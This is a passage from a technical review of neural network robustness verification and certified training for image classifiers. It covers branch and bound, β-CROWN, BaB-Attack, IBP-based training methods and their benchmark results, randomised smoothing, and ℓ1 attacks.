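Splitting the first ReLU settles the case where it is inactive. Splitting the second settles the two remaining cases, so y never exceeds 2 and the network is verified. If the limit had been 1.9, no amount of splitting would have produced a proof, because y is 2 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. The verifier would have returned that input as a counterexample from the case where both ReLUs are active.

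*Branch and Bound for PL-NN Verification* (2019) presents this procedure as a general framework that includes earlier exact methods as special cases. Its speed depends on how quickly the verifier can bound each case and on which ReLUs it splits. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) points out that splitting becomes less effective on larger networks, because each split settles only one of many unstable ReLUs.

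Each split also adds a condition on the inputs. On the inactive side of the first ReLU, for instance, x₁ + x₂ is at most 0. A linear program can use this condition directly, but plain CROWN can't. Wang and colleagues' method, β-CROWN, adds it to the bound with a multiplier β. Suppose the verifier needs an upper bound on 2x₁ + x₂ in this case. Over the whole square of inputs the maximum is 3. Now consider

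$$2x_1 + x_2 - \beta\,(x_1+x_2), \qquad \beta \ge 0$$

Wherever x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the added term is zero or positive, so the maximum of the new expression is still an upper bound. With β = 1, the expression reduces to x₁ and the bound falls from 3 to 1, the exact maximum. β-CROWN chooses the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient ascent.

Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with an older verifier that bounds each case with a linear program. They ran both on 100 problems for a CIFAR-10 network, using the same rule for choosing which ReLU to split. The older verifier took 2,368 seconds on average and ran out of time on 36% of the problems, while β-CROWN took 226 seconds and ran out of time on 6%. β-CROWN examined about 510,000 cases per problem, while the older verifier examined about 1,000.

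### The convex relaxation barrier

Before fast branch and bound was available, researchers hoped to close the gap between attacks and proofs with better relaxations alone. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested how far this could go in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that CROWN and many similar methods approximate the same ideal bound. For ReLU networks, this bound comes from a linear program that uses the triangle for every unstable ReLU and the tightest limits l and u that such programs can provide. They also proved that a family of methods based on the dual problem can't do better than this bound, although these methods had seemed to offer a way around it.

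They then computed the ideal bound, which requires solving linear programs for every neuron. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The table converts their MNIST error rates to accuracies. The exact solver is the mixed-integer solver, run with a one-hour limit. Its two columns show the lowest and highest true robust accuracy consistent with its results.

| Training and hidden layers | ε | PGD | Exact solver, highest | Exact solver, lowest | Ideal relaxation | Faster relaxation |
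|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2 × 100 neurons | 0.03 | 95.83% | 95.82% | 94.22% | 89.96% | 86.60% |
| PGD, 2 × 100 neurons | 0.05 | 93.94% | 93.89% | 88.62% | 76.71% | 66.91% |
| PGD, 2 × 100 neurons | 0.1 | 84.14% | 83.75% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| PGD, 500 neurons | 0.1 | 88.49% | 85.64% | 69.19% | 39.86% | 32.50% |
| On a relaxation, 2 × 100 neurons | 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

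The gap between accuracy under PGD and certified accuracy depends heavily on the network. At ε = 0.1, on the PGD-trained network with two hidden layers, the ideal relaxation certified only about 10 percentage points more than the faster one, and its certified accuracy was 46 points below the network's accuracy under PGD. On a network of the same shape trained to minimise a relaxed bound, the ideal relaxation's certified accuracy was within 4 points of the accuracy under PGD.

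Salman and colleagues also compared each image's certified radius, the largest ε at which a bound proves it safe, with PGD's upper estimate of the distance to the nearest error. On MNIST, for networks trained normally or with PGD, certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than PGD's estimates, even with the ideal relaxation. On CIFAR-10 they were 1.5 to 2 times smaller. These figures come from only ten images per dataset. On the small PGD-trained network of Carlini and colleagues, a gradient attack overestimated the true distances by only about 12% on average. If that is typical, loose bounds account for most of the difference.

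Part of the looseness comes from relaxing each ReLU separately. In the small network, the triangles allow both ReLUs to output 1.5 when both their inputs are 1. Relaxing the two ReLUs together could use the fact that their outputs never add up to more than 2, and would prove the network safe without a split. Looseness also accumulates over layers, because loose limits on early neurons make the triangles of later neurons larger.

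### SDP-FO and β-CROWN on adversarially trained networks

Semidefinite programming (SDP) is one way past the barrier. It rewrites the ReLU y = max(x, 0) as the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0, then relaxes the products of variables jointly for many neurons. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues developed a version called SDP-FO and tested it on adversarially trained networks. SDP-FO takes two to three hours on a GPU to check one image against one wrong class.

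Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on the same networks and quoted SDP-FO's figures from its paper. They also included PRIMA, which relaxes several ReLUs at once. The table gives the share of 200 test images that each method certified, and its last column gives accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack. The limits are 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | CROWN | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β-CROWN | PGD |
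|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0% | 43.4% | 44.5% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 35.5% | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% | 46.0% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% | 32.8% | 38.0% | 46.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5% | 46.0% | 53.5% | 54.0% | 63.5% |

On the MNIST network, β-CROWN proved 70.5% of the images safe, in about 21 seconds per image. Someone who had only CROWN could have concluded that the network had almost no robustness. Loose bounds caused almost all of the 75-point gap between CROWN and PGD.

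The results on CIFAR-10 are less conclusive. β-CROWN left between 3.5 and 18.5 points undecided, even though ε was only a quarter of its usual size. The comparison also can't show whether an attack could make the network misclassify any of the undecided images, because the last column comes from PGD alone.

### Attacks built on branch and bound

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, searched for errors in such images. Their attack, BaB-Attack, looks for a combination of active and inactive ReLUs that contains an error, instead of following a gradient through the pixels. It works as follows:

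1. Run PGD from varied starting points and keep the near misses, the perturbations that came closest to causing an error.
2. Split eight ReLUs at a time, which gives up to 256 cases, and bound all of them on a GPU. Discard the cases that the bounds prove safe. Continue with a random selection of the rest that favours those with the worst bounds.
3. Pass the most suspicious cases to a mixed-integer solver. To shrink the search, fix the ReLUs that have the same state in all the near misses.
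4. At the same time, start from single near misses. Free the ReLUs on which the near misses differ, and let the solver look for a better combination.

They used it on images that had survived AutoAttack and two kinds of targeted PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. They also removed every image that α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on β-CROWN, could prove safe. The table covers all 10,000 test images for each of five adversarially trained networks, one or more of which may also have used a certified loss.

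| Network | ε | Accuracy under standard attacks | Certified | Undecided images | Broken by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 82.18% | 81.71% | 47 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 73.62% | 67.46% | 616 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 48.99% | 47.48% | 151 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 52.30% | 49.65% | 265 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 53.49% | 44.35% | 914 | 6 |

BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for 62 of the 1,993 undecided images, or about 3%. On a sixth network, which had ordinary training, it found them for 26 of 1,207. Each search ran for at most an hour, so more may exist.

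The clearest result is for Network A, which resembles the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues but has layers a quarter of the size. After BaB-Attack, its true robust accuracy must lie between 81.71% and 81.98%. The standard attacks had put it at 82.18%, so they overstated it by less than half a percentage point. They missed errors on 20 to 47 images, or 1% to 3% of the images that an allowed change can break. This is much better evidence about the original limit of 0.3 than Tjeng and colleagues' exact results at 0.1.

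The standard attacks were far stronger than a single run of PGD, and AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack. The result is therefore stronger evidence about how well a thorough test can measure robustness than about ordinary PGD as an attack. Giving the usual kinds of attack more computation helped little. A longer version of Square Attack succeeded on four of the 47 undecided images on network A and three of the 616 on network B.

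Most of the errors that BaB-Attack found on network B came from searching around near misses. Its top-down search, guided by the verifier's bounds, broke only six images, and adding the search around near misses raised this to 31. This suggests that, for many of the errors they missed, gradient attacks had reached points with a similar pattern of active ReLUs but could not find the last few changes.

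### Loose bounds or missed errors

We can compare the two explanations by seeing whether stronger tools settle the undecided images mostly with proofs or mostly with counterexamples.

On PGD-trained networks, these tools mostly produce proofs. In the experiments by Salman and colleagues on the two-layer network at ε = 0.1, PGD could not break 45.7% of test images that the ideal relaxation also could not prove safe. The exact solver proved 27.2% of the test images safe and found errors on 0.4%, leaving 18.1% undecided. On the network with 500 neurons, it proved 29.3% safe and found errors on 2.9%. The 2.9% means that PGD missed at least a quarter of the correctly classified images that an allowed change could break.

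The two vision transformers in the verification competition are a more recent test, on images that had mostly resisted PGD. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 NeuralSAT proved 67 of the 200 images safe, PyRAT 83 and α,β-CROWN 125. None of the three found a counterexample. One of the transformers also had a small IBP term in its training loss.

These results suggest that loose bounds are the main explanation, but they don't show that the undecided images are as safe as the settled ones. Proofs remove only safe images, so any images with errors become a larger share of those still undecided. On network A, where the verifier had settled nearly everything, at least 20 of the last 47 images had errors. On network E, BaB-Attack broke only 6 of 914 images, but the verifier had made much less progress.

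The networks that Salman and colleagues trained on a relaxed bound show the same effect. At ε = 0.3, only 2.9% of test images withstood PGD but could not be certified by the ideal relaxation. The exact solver settled all of them, proving 0.3% of the test images safe and finding errors on 2.6%. Once the bounds were tight, almost all of the remaining gap consisted of errors that PGD had missed. These networks were not trained against PGD, so the proportions may differ for networks that were.

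Counts of proofs and counterexamples are also reliable only if the verifiers are correct. The 2025 competition included SoundnessBench, a set of 50 problems with planted counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, found a counterexample for all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 but wrongly reported 12 other problems as safe, and CORA wrongly reported 18 as safe. A verifier can therefore find counterexamples that PGD tends to miss, at least in a simple network, but a claimed proof may result from a software error.

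According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the competition's earlier rules also allowed a small numerical tolerance, so the judges could in principle accept both a proof and a borderline counterexample for the same problem. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn a rival's proof only if it meets the exact conditions in a fixed test environment. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition as well.

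Most of the robustness in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues would be real even if every image the verifier left undecided had an allowed perturbation that caused an error. Across the five adversarially trained networks, 31,058 images survived the standard attacks, and the verifier proved 29,065 of them safe, or 94%. The share was lowest for network E, at 83%. On the images proved safe, adversarial training made the networks robust to every allowed perturbation, subject to rounding and software errors in the verifier.

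Those networks are small, with two convolutional layers each, and the CIFAR-10 results use a limit of 2/255. At the usual 8/255, the input range of a first-layer ReLU is four times as wide, so more ReLUs become unstable. If the range is centred on zero, the triangle's largest error is also four times as large. Zhang and colleagues say their attack isn't intended for large vision models because current verifiers can't handle them. The leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench classify about 70% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, but these methods therefore can't yet show how many of those images are safe from every allowed attack.

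## Training experiments that minimise a bound on the worst-case loss

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD training minimises the lower bound found by the attack. Certified training therefore helps keep a verifier's bounds tight, which PGD training does not. But it also penalises errors that exist only in the relaxation used to compute the upper bound.

### A bound from the dual problem

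Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, started from the triangle relaxation, which turns the search for the worst case into a linear program that minimises the correct class's lead over a wrong class. Solving this program for every image and every wrong class at each training step would take far too long. But every linear program has a dual problem, and any valid solution to the dual, even a poor one, gives a lower bound on the true minimum. If that bound is positive, no attack in the threat set can make the wrong class score higher than the correct one.

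They showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified network gives a valid dual solution. The pass is CROWN's calculation with the slopes fixed. Below each unstable ReLU, whose input lies between l and u, it uses a line of slope u/(u − l), parallel to the upper edge of the triangle. Putting the resulting leads into cross-entropy gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which ordinary gradient training can lower. The method also needs l and u for every hidden neuron, and computing these in the same way, layer by layer, takes most of the computation. A small MNIST network took about five hours to train on one graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times as much work as ordinary training.

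The table shows test error on MNIST at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1.

| | Ordinary training | Training on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.07% | 1.80% |
| FGSM | 50.01% | 3.93% |
| PGD | 81.68% | 4.11% |
| Proved upper limit | 100% | 5.82% |

No attack within the limit can raise the second network's test error above 5.82%. Tjeng and colleagues later used an exact solver to show that the true worst-case error of a network trained in this way was 4.38%, so most of the gap between the error PGD found and the proven limit came from loose bounds. The training reduced ordinary accuracy much more on harder data such as Fashion-MNIST, where error on unaltered images rose from 9.36% to 21.73%.

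### Interval bounds and the gradual growth of ε

Training on interval bounds (IBP) takes much less computation, but the intervals can become very wide in an untrained network. For example, each neuron might add up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Positive and negative terms largely cancel in the neuron's value, but the interval widths all add up, so the interval becomes ten times as wide. After three such layers, an uncertainty of 0.3 per pixel has grown to 300. A loss computed from such intervals contains almost no information about the image, and the easiest way to lower it is to make the network's output independent of its input.

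IBP training therefore starts with ε at zero and raises it gradually. As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, the original method needed hundreds of epochs for this. It also shifted gradually from the ordinary loss to the bounded one:

$$\kappa\,L_{\text{clean}} + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

with κ falling from 1 to 0. Newer versions choose starting weights that keep the intervals from exploding and add a penalty that controls how many neurons are active. They can then raise ε much faster, exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that.

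CROWN-IBP uses intervals to bound the hidden neurons and a CROWN backward pass only for the final scores. This bounds the loss more tightly than intervals alone, with a moderate amount of computation. During training, it can shift gradually from this bound to the plain interval bound.

At a limit of 0.3, one CROWN-IBP network for MNIST kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and it provably classifies 93.32% of the test images correctly under every perturbation within that limit. Its true robust accuracy is therefore known to within 0.64 percentage points. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of at most 88.50%, so the CROWN-IBP network is more robust by at least 4.8 points, and no future attack can change that. The two networks have different architectures, however, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

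### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Training on interval bounds often gives better networks than training on tighter linear relaxations. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training. One would expect tighter bounds to make better training losses, because they penalise fewer errors that no attack in the threat set could cause.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports two explanations from earlier work: losses from tighter relaxations are less smooth, and they can be discontinuous and very sensitive to the weights. A discontinuity can arise with a single ReLU. Let y = max(0, x), with x between −1 and u, and suppose we need an upper bound on x − y, whose true maximum is 0. A linear relaxation needs a line below the ReLU. A natural rule for keeping the relaxed region small is to use y ≥ x when u is greater than 1 and y ≥ 0 otherwise.

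| u | Linear bound on x − y | Interval bound on x − y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 |

The linear bound is never worse than the interval bound, but it drops suddenly as u passes 1, while the interval bound changes smoothly. Gradient training adjusts weights in small steps according to the local slope, which does not indicate that the drop is near.

Training also changes the network in ways that make the bound tighter. Mao and colleagues measure this with propagation tightness, the width of the best possible output interval divided by the width that IBP computes. It can come close to 1 on IBP-trained networks, so IBP, which is very loose on ordinary networks, can be nearly exact on these. Melis and colleagues note that training on other relaxations doesn't have this effect. The constraints that make the intervals tight also limit what the network can learn, which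 helps explain why IBP-trained networks have low accuracy on unaltered images.

The advantage of training with looser bounds depends on the perturbation size ε. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues found that IBP had higher certified accuracy than CROWN-IBP at ε = 8/255 (35.28% against 32.59%) but lower at 2/255 (55.99% against 57.11%). When Kaulen and colleagues tuned CROWN-IBP, it worked best at 8/255 if training ended on almost pure interval bounds, while at 2/255 it was better to keep more of the tighter bound.

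### Hybrids of attack and bound

If interval bounds constrain the network too much, a developer can train on a weaker version of them and use a stronger verifier for the proof. An early example is IBP-R, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues introduced in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022). It trains on attacks from a region at least 1.6 times as wide as the threat set, to leave a margin of robustness. It also adds a penalty of ½·|l|·u for each unstable ReLU, which is the area of its triangle relaxation, with l and u computed by IBP. It drops the penalty for any image that the attack has already caused the network to misclassify, because there is no robustness to prove. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the trained networks averaged 78.19% accuracy on unaltered images and 66.39% under attack, and branch and bound certified 61.97%.

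SABR computes interval bounds over a small box near a PGD point instead of over the whole threat set. The box has radius λε and is centred on the PGD point, moved inwards just enough to keep the box inside the threat set. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50 and can change by at most ε = 0.10, the attack moves it to 0.60, and λ is 0.2, then the box has radius 0.02, is centred at 0.58 and runs from 0.56 to 0.60. SABR is the same as PGD training when λ = 0 and the same as IBP when λ = 1.

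MTL-IBP mixes the two losses directly:

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}$$

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of losses as expressive if one parameter moves it continuously from the attack loss to the bounded loss. SABR and two other mixtures tested in the paper are expressive. One of the two averages the class scores inside the loss, and the other averages the logarithms of the losses. All three performed about equally well once tuned, which suggests that the adjustable mixture matters more than its exact form.

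None of these hybrid losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose the attack finds a loss of 0.5, the true maximum is 1.5, the interval bound is 8 and α is 0.01. The MTL-IBP loss is then 0.01 × 8 + 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.575. This is below 0.69, the lowest loss an error can have, but it isn't proof that the image is safe from attack, because it is also below the true maximum. SABR's box in the example covers a fifth of each pixel's range, so an error elsewhere in the threat set may not affect the loss.

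The guarantee comes from verification after training. The developer runs a branch-and-bound verifier on the trained network, often for up to 1,000 seconds per test image, and counts only the images that the verifier proves safe. These proofs are valid regardless of how the network was trained, and the training loss affects only how many images the verifier can prove safe.

De Palma and colleagues found, on held-out CIFAR-10 images, that the mixture that best estimated the worst-case loss did not produce the best network. They could not compute the true worst-case loss, so they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each wrong class to get a tight upper bound on it. The networks with the best balance of ordinary and bounded loss came from training losses that were too high on average at 2/255 and below the branch-and-bound value at 8/255.

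The hybrids can also use weaker attacks than PGD training needs. De Palma and colleagues used a one-step attack in all their experiments except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* reports that such networks show no catastrophic overfitting on the usual certified-training benchmarks. This may be because IBP training leaves fewer kinks in the loss surface to mislead a gradient attack. Mao and colleagues sampled random points in the threat set and counted the neurons that switched between active and inactive. On MNIST at 0.1, about a third as many neurons switched in an IBP-trained network as in an adversarially trained one.

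### PGD and certified training on the same network

Published comparisons of these methods often mix results from different training schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning. Mao and colleagues therefore trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with each method, using one software library. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy.

| Setting | Training | Unaltered | Under attack | Certified |
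|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | PGD | 99.43% | 93.83% | ≈ 0% |
| | IBP | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 98.48% | 94.29% | 93.90% |
| | SABR | 98.66% | 94.46% | 93.68% |
| | MTL-IBP | 98.74% | 94.55% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | ≈ 0% |
| | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.28% | 57.11% |
| | SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% |
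| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | ≈ 0% |
| | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% | 32.77% | 32.59% |
| | SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

The zeros for PGD training mean only that the verifier failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. A timeout doesn't show that an attack on the image can succeed, and ten failures in a row would not be very surprising even if the verifier could prove robustness for a fifth of the whole test set. Mao and colleagues also used AutoAttack on the PGD-trained networks but PGD plus a branch-and-bound attack on the others.

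We know the true robust accuracy of the certified networks almost exactly. For IBP, it lies in a range at most half a percentage point wide in all three settings. For the PGD-trained networks, we have only an upper bound.

On MNIST, TAPS, a method that uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, had a certified accuracy of 93.95%. The PGD-trained network had an accuracy of 93.83% under AutoAttack, so the TAPS network is more robust even if AutoAttack found an adversarial example for every image that has one. The proven margin is only 12 images in 10,000, and another training run could reverse the ranking.

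At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, PGD training probably gives a more robust network than MTL-IBP. The MTL-IBP network's true robust accuracy is at most 67.69%, so the PGD-trained network could be worse only if AutoAttack missed errors on nearly 5% of the test images. On smaller adversarially trained networks, the branch-and-bound attack of Zhang and colleagues found missed errors on only about 0.1% of test images, although it left others undecided.

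The near tie at 8/255 is misleading because the PGD baseline is weak. The much older network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at that limit. With the same library and architecture, EDAC, a newer form of adversarial training, reached 42.48%. A certified network with 35% would be more robust than either of these only if AutoAttack had missed errors on 7% to 9% of the test images. Certified training also lowers ordinary accuracy by about 24 points here, compared with less than one point on MNIST.

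Certified networks tend to fail certification on the same images. Mao and colleagues tested six certified networks on the MNIST test images at a perturbation size of 0.3. On 452 images, none of the six could be proved robust. If the failures were independent, there would have been almost no such images. Some images seem to be hard to certify regardless of the training method.

### Trade-off curves and newer methods

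Methods can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing them at one setting each can mislead. A method that certifies one more image in a hundred than its rival may classify five fewer correctly without an attack, and the rival might make the same trade at a different setting. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared whole trade-off curves. For each method, an automatic optimiser tried 300 settings, and they kept those that no other setting beat on both measures. The table shows the point they chose from each CIFAR-10 curve to compare with Mao and colleagues' results.

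| Training | Unaltered, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Unaltered, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | 80.15% | 64.44% | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

Much of the apparent progress at 2/255 arose because the older methods were poorly tuned. In the earlier comparison, MTL-IBP led CROWN-IBP by 11.2 points on unaltered images and 7.3 points in certified accuracy. With equal tuning, both leads shrink to about 3.6 points. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the best combined curve, and plain IBP is among the best. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that certified training has improved only marginally at large limits since IBP.

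Even these figures are too high as predictions for new images, because Kaulen and colleagues, like most of the field, chose settings by their results on the test set. When they chose settings on separate validation images instead, every curve at 2/255 and almost every curve at 8/255 was worse.

Melis and colleagues proposed AD-CERT in 2026. It uses a PGD-trained network as the teacher for a second network, the student, which has the same architecture. The attack part of the loss trains the student to give the same class probabilities on a perturbed image as the teacher gives on the original, and the other part is the usual IBP loss. Matching the teacher's probabilities sets a finite target, whereas ordinary adversarial training can always lower its loss a little further by widening the gap between the class scores.

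| Setting | Network | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | ≈ 0% |
| | Student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | ≈ 0% |
| | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | ≈ 0% |
| | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks in every setting they tried. But their lead over the tuned results of Kaulen and colleagues on CIFAR-10 is only about half a point. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the tuned MTL-IBP has higher certified accuracy (30.67% against 28.19%) and nearly the same accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the student also lost 20 points of accuracy on unaltered images, so a robust teacher has not removed the main drawback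 of certification at that limit.

### Certified training as protection against attacks

Certified training is usually considered worse than adversarial training for developers who care more about resisting attacks than about proofs, because the best adversarially trained networks keep much higher accuracy under attack. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* points out exceptions. With long training schedules, IBP made relatively shallow networks more robust to attacks than adversarial training did, on MNIST at 0.3 and 0.4 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

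The same-architecture results support this on MNIST but barely on CIFAR-10. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, all the certified methods were more accurate under attack than PGD training, by up to 0.8 points, though EDAC beat them all with 95.02%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SABR beat PGD by 0.2 points, and the PGD baseline was weak.

The settings for most of these networks were chosen for certified accuracy and may not suit robustness to attacks. De Palma and colleagues found that accuracy under attack can rise and then fall as α increases. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* reports that published certified networks do worse under attack than networks whose α was tuned for accuracy under attack. A small amount of interval loss may therefore improve that accuracy even when a large amount reduces it.

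### Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks

Randomised smoothing gets certificates without bounding each neuron. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote much. If the leading class wins at least a share p₀ of the votes and the runner-up at most p₁, no change with an ℓ2 length below

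$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_0) - \Phi^{-1}(p_1)\Big)$$

can alter the answer. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, r is about 0.64.

Smoothing works with almost any architecture, but it needs many runs of the network for each image. Because it estimates the vote shares from samples, the certificate holds only with high probability. The certificate also applies to the vote over many runs, so it doesn't show whether a PGD-trained network is robust when run once per image, as is normal. An ℓ2 certificate also guarantees little against ℓ∞ changes. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.64/√3072, or about 3/255.

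Lipschitz methods limit how fast the network's output can change. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le K\,\|x - x'\|$$

for all inputs x and x′. If each class score can change by at most 1 per unit of change to the image, and the correct class leads by 2, then no change smaller than 1 can overturn the answer. For ordinary networks, as Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, explain, limits that hold for all inputs are usually too loose to be useful, and the exact constant near one image is intractable to compute. Some researchers therefore design networks whose constant is 1 by construction. One of these, SortNet, has 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about five points more than the best ReLU networks, and 54.84% on unaltered images. At 2/255 it certifies only 56.94%, well below SABR and MTL-IBP.

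Han and Kim start from an adversarially trained ReLU network instead. They replace the unstable ReLUs that loosen the bounds most with linear functions, which need no relaxation, and then continue adversarial training. They report that this improves certified robustness without certified training.

### Whether certificates make a system secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates do not yet make deployed systems secure. In research papers, the test images are clean and their correct labels are known. A deployed network receives an image that may already have been altered, and nobody knows its label. A certificate then guarantees only that the network would give the same answer for every nearby image. That answer may be wrong, and even an adversarial example can have a certificate. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a certificate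 for every input.

Wong and Kolter had already limited this objection by proving that if a network gives the same answer everywhere within ε of the image it receives, no change of size ε or less can have turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The original image would also lie within ε, so the network would have given it the same answer. An attacker who stays within ε can therefore cause an error only on images without a certificate. A system could send those images to a person for review, but this would also hold back many harmless ones.

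Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who is known to stay within the limit, but question whether real attackers do. Someone who changes each pixel by 0.5 may reach a region where the wrong answer has a certificate for 0.3. Changing the norm can have the same effect, since an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 distance of only 8/255, equivalent to a small change in one colour value. They also warn that published certificates can help an attacker by showing where adversarial examples cannot be, and recommend giving certificates only to trusted users.

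Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent about other security measures. They support this prediction partly by analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee of confidentiality that can end up being used as advertising. They also reject the objection that certificates are still research tools for experts, because non-technical decision-makers will read the claims too.

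*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) distinguishes certificates attached to individual predictions from certification as part of training, and argues that certification is useful mainly in training. On that view, a certified network can be worth having even if its users never see a certificate. The objections about altered inputs and unknown labels also do little to undermine the accuracies reported above, which were measured on test images with known labels and show how many of those images are safe within the stated limit.

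## Sparse, ℓ1 and geometric changes to images

Most of the results so far concern ℓ∞ limits, under which an attacker can change every pixel a little. Other limits allow large changes to a few pixels, or a shift of the whole picture. PGD can search these sets badly and miss errors that a better search would find. Training on a poor search can also leave a network with errors that the training was supposed to remove. Both problems differ from a network failing on a kind of change it never trained on.

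### ℓ1 limits and the edges of the pixel range

An ℓ1 limit caps the total size of the changes. PGD steps in the direction that raises the loss most for a given step size, which under ℓ1 means changing only one colour value. If three values have slopes of 5, 4 and 1, changing the first by 1 raises the loss by about 5, while changing the first two by 0.5 each raises it by only about 4.5. A ten-step attack of this kind therefore changes at most ten of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image.

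Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proposed a less sparse step in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. Their attack, SLIDE, changes the values with the steepest slopes, typically the top 1%, by equal amounts. It skips any value already at 0 or 1 that the gradient would push further out.

Croce and Hein (2021) give a better justification for such steps in *Mind the Box*. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the real threat set is the part of the ℓ1 ball that lies inside this box. A value of 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, so the attacker must apply the rest of the step to the value with the next steepest gradient, and so on. For random images and an ℓ1 limit of 12, the steepest step then changes about 25 values.

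The usual projection, which first returns a point to the ℓ1 ball and then clips it to valid pixel values, is also inexact because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.5, their total change is limited to 0.5, and a step moves them to 1.5 and 0.9. The changes of 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1. Projection onto the ball subtracts 0.25 from each pixel, which gives 1.25 and 0.65, and clipping lowers the first to 1.0. The total change is now 0.25, half of what is allowed. The nearest point that meets both conditions is 1.0 and 0.9, which uses the full 0.5. Croce and Hein showed how to compute this exact projection in about the same time as the usual one.

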